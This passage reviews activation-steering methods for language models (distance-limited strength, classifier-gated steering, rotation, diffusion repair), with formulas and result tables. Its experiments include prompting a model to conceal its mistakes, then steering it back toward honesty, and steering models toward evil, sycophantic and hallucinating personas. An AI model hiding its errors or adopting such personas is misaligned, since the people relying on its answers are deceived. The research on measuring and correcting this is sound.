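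To compare methods at the same shift in behaviour, a researcher could raise each method's steering strength, m, until the average concept grade on held-out prompts reaches a shared target, such as 1.7, and then compare relevance, fluency and benchmark scores. Choosing the strength that gives each method its best overall score doesn't guarantee equal shifts. Repeating the comparison at a lower and a higher target would show whether the ranking of the methods changes with the size of the shift.

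The methods should also have access to the same layers. Otherwise, comparing a vector at one layer with adapters at four, or with edits to the whole network, mixes the effect of the method with the effect of how much of the network it changes. If some methods work best at particular layers, researchers could choose the layers for each method from the same set.

Equal tuning effort means the same training examples and the same number of settings tried. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, the average over 80 answers has a standard error of 0.067. The best-scoring of 125 equally good settings will then score about 0.17 too high on the prompts used to choose it. Testing on new prompts removes this bias, but trying more settings can still find one that really is better.

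Finally, the test has to be large enough to detect the differences in question. Under the same assumption about the spread of scores, detecting a difference of 0.05 at two standard errors requires about 1,150 independent answers per method, more than fourteen times as many as Xu and colleagues had.

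## Can a model be steered without leaving its valid region?

A model can be steered within its valid region only approximately. Several methods keep steered activations closer to ordinary ones or change fewer activations, and they often preserve more quality than adding a fixed vector does. But nobody can measure the valid region directly, so each method relies on a substitute that fails in its own way, such as distance from a sample, a classifier's boundary, the activation's length or a learned model of ordinary activations.

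### Limiting the strength

The simplest approach is to limit the steering strength m so that the activation stays within the valid region. The limit differs between tokens, so a single value of m will be too weak for some and too strong for others. *In-Distribution Steering*, a method by Vogels and colleagues, sets m separately for every token and layer.

The method starts with two sets of prompts, one on which the model already shows the behaviour and one on which it doesn't. The steering vector is the difference between the two sets' average activations at the last prompt token. The limit, ε, is the 95th-percentile Mahalanobis distance described earlier, computed from the first set. The method keeps only enough directions to account for 40 percent of the variance, because distances become unreliable in thousands of dimensions.

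Let x be a new activation in this reduced space, measured from the average of the concept examples and rescaled so that they vary equally in every direction. Let w be the steering vector in the same units. The largest m that keeps the distance within ε is the larger solution of a quadratic equation:

$$m = \frac{-w\cdot x + \sqrt{(w\cdot x)^2 - \|w\|^2\,(\|x\|^2 - \varepsilon^2)}}{\|w\|^2}$$

If the number under the root is negative, the steered path never enters the region, and the method uses the m that brings the activation closest to the region. The method steers only in layers where the vector separates the two sets of prompts well.

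Suppose w = (1, 0) and ε = 2. For an activation at (−3, 1), m = 4.73, which moves it across the region to the far edge. An activation at (1, 1) is already inside the region, so m is smaller, at 0.73. For one at (−3, 3), m = 3, which moves it to (0, 3), still outside the region. An activation at (3, 1) is already past the far edge, so m = −1.27 and the formula steers it backwards.

Vogels and colleagues tested the method on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table averages their results for free writing. An effect of 0.39 means steering corrected 39 percent of the answers that had lacked the behaviour, and a negative effect means it spoiled answers that had been right. MERA, a rival method, sets the steering strength from a classifier's predictions and has no distance limit.

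| Strength | Effect: hallucination and short-sightedness | Perplexity | Effect: refusal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited by distance | 0.39 | 4.2 | 0.86 | 5.8 |
| Set by MERA | 0.38 | 4.2 | −0.22 | 14.5 |
| Fixed at 1 | 0.05 | 3.9 | 0.84 | 5.1 |
| Fixed at 1.5 | 0.07 | 3.9 | 0.66 | 5.9 |

The refusal columns show what the limit is good for. MERA did as well as the distance limit on the first two behaviours, then fell apart on refusal, where its average strength on the smaller Gemma model was more than twice as high. (The researchers had calibrated MERA on a set of spam messages, which can't have helped.)

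The case against fixed strengths is weaker. A strength of 1 was about right for refusal, where it matched the distance limit with lower perplexity on all six models. It was evidently too low for the other two behaviours, for which the distance limit allowed about three to four times as much steering on the smaller Gemma model. Tuning one fixed strength for each behaviour might have closed much of the gap, so these results mainly show that the distance limit can replace that tuning.

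The limit takes little computation, but it ignores the directions that the method discards, so it can be far too high. If just a tenth of the steering vector's length lies in the directions that the method keeps, the formula allows roughly ten times the strength it would allow if the whole vector lay in them. Keeping more directions isn't an easy fix, because steering worked best in the researchers' tests when they kept between 30 and 42 percent of the variance.

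### Steering only where it is needed

Activations that already show the concept don't need to be steered. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster and colleagues train a classifier to separate, for example, honest responses from dishonest ones, and steer a token only if its activation lies on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary.

Let v be the classifier's direction, scaled to length 1, and let ρ = h·v be the activation's projection, its position along that direction. The boundary is at t. When ρ is at least t, both of their methods leave the activation alone. When ρ is below t, the first moves the activation to a fixed target s, and the second mirrors it across the boundary:

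$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,v \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + 2m(t - \rho)\,v$$

With t = 2, s = 6 and m = 1, the first method changes projections of −1 and 1.9 to 6, while the second changes −1 to 5 and 1.9 to 2.1. Both methods leave a projection of 3 unchanged.

The target method treats a token just below the boundary as severely as one far below it, while mirroring barely changes the closer token. In practice, both methods change activations more than the example suggests. For honesty, the researchers set m to 4 when mirroring, which puts a token seven times as far above the boundary as it had been below. For the target method, they set the target 36 standard deviations above the honest average. This is less extreme than it sounds, because they computed the standard deviation from averages over whole responses, which vary much less than single tokens. Still, neither method ensures that the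 result stays near ordinary activations; they limit only the number of tokens they change.

Herbster and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3.3-70B with a system prompt that told the model to conceal its mistakes or to be dismissive. Without steering, this prompt lowered honesty to 24 out of 100 and compassion to 25. For each method, they chose the setting with the highest trait score among those that kept at least 90 percent of normal coherence.

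| Trait | Method | Trait score | Coherence | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | every token, fixed m | 75 | 89 | −13 |
| | target | 77 | 87 | −16 |
| | mirror | 62 | 89 | −3 |
| Compassion | every token, fixed m | 78 | 87 | −7 |
| | target | 75 | 91 | −4 |
| | mirror | 71 | 95 | 0 |

Mirroring reduced ability the least in both cases, but it also changed behaviour the least, so part of its advantage may come from weaker steering. The compassion results are more persuasive because the target method scored 3 points lower on compassion than steering every token, but 4 points higher on coherence and about 3 points higher on MMLU.

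For honesty, the target method did no better than steering every token, because it also altered neutral tokens. The classifier had learned to separate honest accounts of a failure from dishonest ones, so its training gave no basis for placing a chemistry question on either side. This error affected mirroring less, presumably because mirroring moves tokens near the boundary only slightly. On Qwen3.6-27B, the target method preserved ability under honesty steering too, but honesty reached only 66, compared with 80 from steering every token.

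Selective steering also led to less repetition in long conversations. Over ten turns of compassion steering, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4 to 18 percent when every token was steered by the same amount, but stayed level when mirroring was used. The check added almost no time on the 70B model, which took about 61 milliseconds per token with or without it. Finding a suitable layer for each new model beforehand takes more work. The best layers were about a third of the way through Llama and halfway through Qwen.

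### Rotating instead of adding

Adding a vector usually makes an activation longer. Rotation turns the activation toward the concept and keeps its length. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, do this inside a fixed plane. One axis, b₁, is a difference of means. To find the other, b₂, they compute a difference of means at every layer, take the main direction in which these vary, and remove its overlap with b₁. If Ph is the part of the activation that lies in the plane, the activation steered to an angle θ is

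$$h' = h - Ph + \|Ph\|\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2)$$

Suppose the part of an activation in the plane is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the part outside has length 12, so the total length is 13. Rotating to θ = 0 changes (3, 4) to (5, 0) and leaves the total length at 13. Adding 2 along b₁ would also raise the first coordinate to 5, but the total length would grow to 13.6.

Rotation therefore can't raise the concept's coordinate above 5, whatever angle the user chooses. It also reduces the second coordinate from 4 to 0, which addition doesn't do. If that coordinate carried information the task needs, the rotation has erased it.

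Vu and Nguyen apply the rotation to the input of each attention and MLP block, just after normalisation. They tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, changing the angle in 10-degree steps around the full circle. Models with 7 billion parameters or more stayed coherent at every angle. The two 3B models often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles, some of which switched into other languages. An adaptive version, which rotates an activation only if it already points toward b₁, brought perplexity much closer to normal. Even so, Qwen2.5-3B lost accuracy on the benchmarks between 160 and 280 degrees. The rotation had not changed the length of any activation, so preserving length is not enough to keep a model working.

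*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) attributes such failures to the rotation formula, which it incorrectly says changes the activation's length. The formula leaves the part outside the plane unchanged and preserves the length of the part inside it. Because the two parts are at right angles, the total length can't change.

Their own method also differs in that it rotates every activation *by* the same angle instead of *to* the same angle. Suppose two tokens have the coordinates (3, 4) and (4, 3) in the plane. Rotating both to θ = 0 gives (5, 0) for each, which erases the difference between them in that plane. Rotating both by the 53 degrees that brings the first to θ = 0 gives (5, 0) and (4.8, −1.4), so they stay distinct. The method also acts only in layers where the average activations with and without the concept point in opposite directions along b₁.

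The scores below are from 100 school maths problems. Dang and Ngo ran each method at the angle that had the strongest effect on behaviour.

| Model | Unsteered | Same final angle | Same final angle, adaptive | Selective Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

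Selective Steering kept accuracy close to normal on all four, and its perplexity stayed below the researchers' danger level at every angle on all eight models they tested. I would be cautious about the zeros for Gemma-2-9B, because Vu and Nguyen got coherent text from that model at every angle. The two groups may have applied the older method differently.

Dang and Ngo report that both of their changes were necessary. Since the old formula also preserves length, the new rotation probably helps by keeping tokens distinct.

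Other evidence on length is mixed. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) found that activations at a given layer have very similar lengths in four models, so it restores the original length after steering. This finding shows that a much longer activation is unusual, but not that later layers decode it badly. When Aparin and Gaintseva steered strongly, restoring the length made perplexity worse. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), rotation protected against harmful requests better than a matched additive step, and both left harmless prompts largely undisturbed. However, that result concerns the effect on the target and is only weak evidence about fluency.

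Rotation is also easy to combine with selective steering. *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes Spherical Steering, which compares an activation with the concept direction and its exact opposite, and rotates the activation only if it is close enough to the opposite.

### Repairing the activation afterwards

Another strategy is to let the activation leave the region and then bring it back. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, do this with a diffusion model. Many image generators are diffusion models, and they can turn a crude edit into a realistic picture by adding noise and then removing it. Luo, Feng and colleagues apply the same process to steered activations. Their method needs no assumption about the region's shape, unlike the curves that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted through days and months.

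They recorded a billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model as it read web pages. During training, they mix each activation z with random noise ε in a random proportion t:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,\varepsilon$$

The network takes this mixture and t as input and learns to predict ε − z, the direction from the clean activation to the noise. Starting from noise and taking small steps in the opposite direction produces a vector that resembles an activation.

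The repair method adds mv to the activation as usual and rescales the result to standard units. It then mixes in an equal share of noise (t = 0.5), removes the noise in 20 steps and undoes the rescaling. More noise would permit a larger correction but preserve less of the original.

A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose ordinary activations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in some direction, and the noise has standard deviation 1. A perfect denoiser starting from t = 0.5 then keeps, on average, this fraction of any displacement in that direction:

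$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}$$

The fraction is 0.95 for σ = 3, 0.71 for σ = 1 and 0.10 for σ = 0.1. Denoising mostly preserves a push along directions where activations usually vary a lot, and removes it along directions where they hardly vary. Real activations are not normally distributed, and a trained network can learn more complicated distributions, but the principle should still apply.

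Denoising therefore also undoes part of the steering, so comparing results at equal m would be unfair. Luo, Feng and colleagues instead compare whole curves of concept against fluency, with a judge model grading both. They ran two main tests on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

The first test used 500 randomly chosen directions from a sparse autoencoder, five instructions for each, and vectors 0.2 to 2 times as long as the average activation. The repaired outputs had higher concept grades at the same fluency. Wrong labels, which Jørgensen and Hansen blamed, can't be the only reason such directions steer badly, because the repair made the outputs match the same labels better.

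The second test steered the chat version toward three personas, evil, sycophantic and hallucinating, with 200 answers for each. Repair improved the curve for all three, although the diffusion model had learned from the base model's activations rather than the chat model's. For the evil persona, fluency was 34 out of 100 at m = 2 without repair and at m = 3 with it. The higher concept scores at equal fluency are stronger evidence that repair helps than the higher m, because losing 29 percent of the push would alone reduce an m of 3 to about 2.1.

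Repair makes strong steering less destructive, but a fluency of 34 is still poor. The sparse-autoencoder examples that the researchers print come from settings with average fluency grades of 0.56 and 0.65 out of 2.

Larger diffusion models gave better repairs. Luo, Feng and colleagues trained diffusion models with 0.5, 0.9, 1.7 and 3.3 billion parameters for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, which they steered toward positive sentiment. The average of the concept and fluency grades rose with training compute, closely tracking the fall in the diffusion model's loss. They averaged only over steering vectors at least as long as a typical activation, where repair helps most, so the gain at moderate strengths is probably smaller. Improvement also requires much more compute, about 60 times as much to halve the gap between the diffusion loss and its estimated minimum.

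Training took up to 5.6 days on a single A100 graphics processor, which is affordable. Running the repair is the larger burden, because the diffusion model for the 8B Llama has 3.4 billion parameters, and 20 passes through it for every steered token require roughly eight times the computation of the language model itself. The repair also slightly reduces quality. Adding noise to unsteered activations and then denoising them raised the base model's loss on web text by 0.051, or about 5 percent in perplexity, and the chat model's by 0.086.

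### What the repair reveals about the cause

This is close to the test proposed earlier, of moving steered activations back toward ordinary ones while holding preference fixed, and fluency did recover. The result is much better evidence than a well-fitting curve, because Luo, Feng and colleagues changed the supposed cause and measured the effect. It also shows that lost fluency isn't simply a result of expressing the concept more strongly, since the correction improved fluency at an equal concept grade.

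Denoising could help in other ways, though, such as by breaking up loops with the fresh noise it adds at each token. In one example, the unrepaired model wrote "I was a very good student" over and over, and the repaired one continued with a normal sentence. But every version of the diffusion model adds the same amount of noise, so noise alone can't explain why the better-trained ones did better.

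Denoising may also improve the steering vector itself, and this explanation is harder to rule out. A difference of means or a sparse-autoencoder direction contains components that are unrelated to the concept, and some of them may badly disturb the output, as Azizi and colleagues found with their most sensitive directions. Denoising may remove these components because ordinary activations rarely vary along them. Fluency would then recover because the harmful components were gone, rather than because the activations had returned to typical values.

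Two simple controls would help separate these explanations. One is to shrink each direction by the fraction in the formula above, with no neural network. If that works nearly as well, the region's detailed shape matters little. The other is to average the corrections that the diffusion model makes for a given steering vector and add that average to the vector. If this fixed correction recovers most of the fluency, the problem was in the original vector. If the correction has to differ from token to token, the shape of the region is a better explanation.

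### Typical activations can still be wrong

Which activations count as typical depends on the sample. Vogels and colleagues compute their region from the last tokens of one set of prompts, then apply it to every token the model writes. A normal activation in the middle of a story might lie far outside a region computed from multiple-choice questions, and the formula would then push it toward that region. Web pages are a much broader sample, but the larger loss on the chat model suggests that even a billion activations from one source don't transfer perfectly.

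The diffusion model also processes each token's activation separately. It may therefore miss repetition, because a language model that writes "good good good" may have an ordinary activation at every step. Luo, Feng and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest modelling several tokens together.

The more basic problem is that none of these methods directly checks the activation against the task in the prompt, although training with SPLIT does so indirectly because its loss includes the probability of suitable answers. In one of Luo, Feng and colleagues' examples, the prompt was to solve x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0, and the steering direction represented proper nouns and significant dates. The model wrote a long list of lettered answer options without repair, and a fairly readable story about a "supercomputer equation" published in 1983 with repair. The repaired text fits the concept much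 better, but neither version gives the solution, which is 4.
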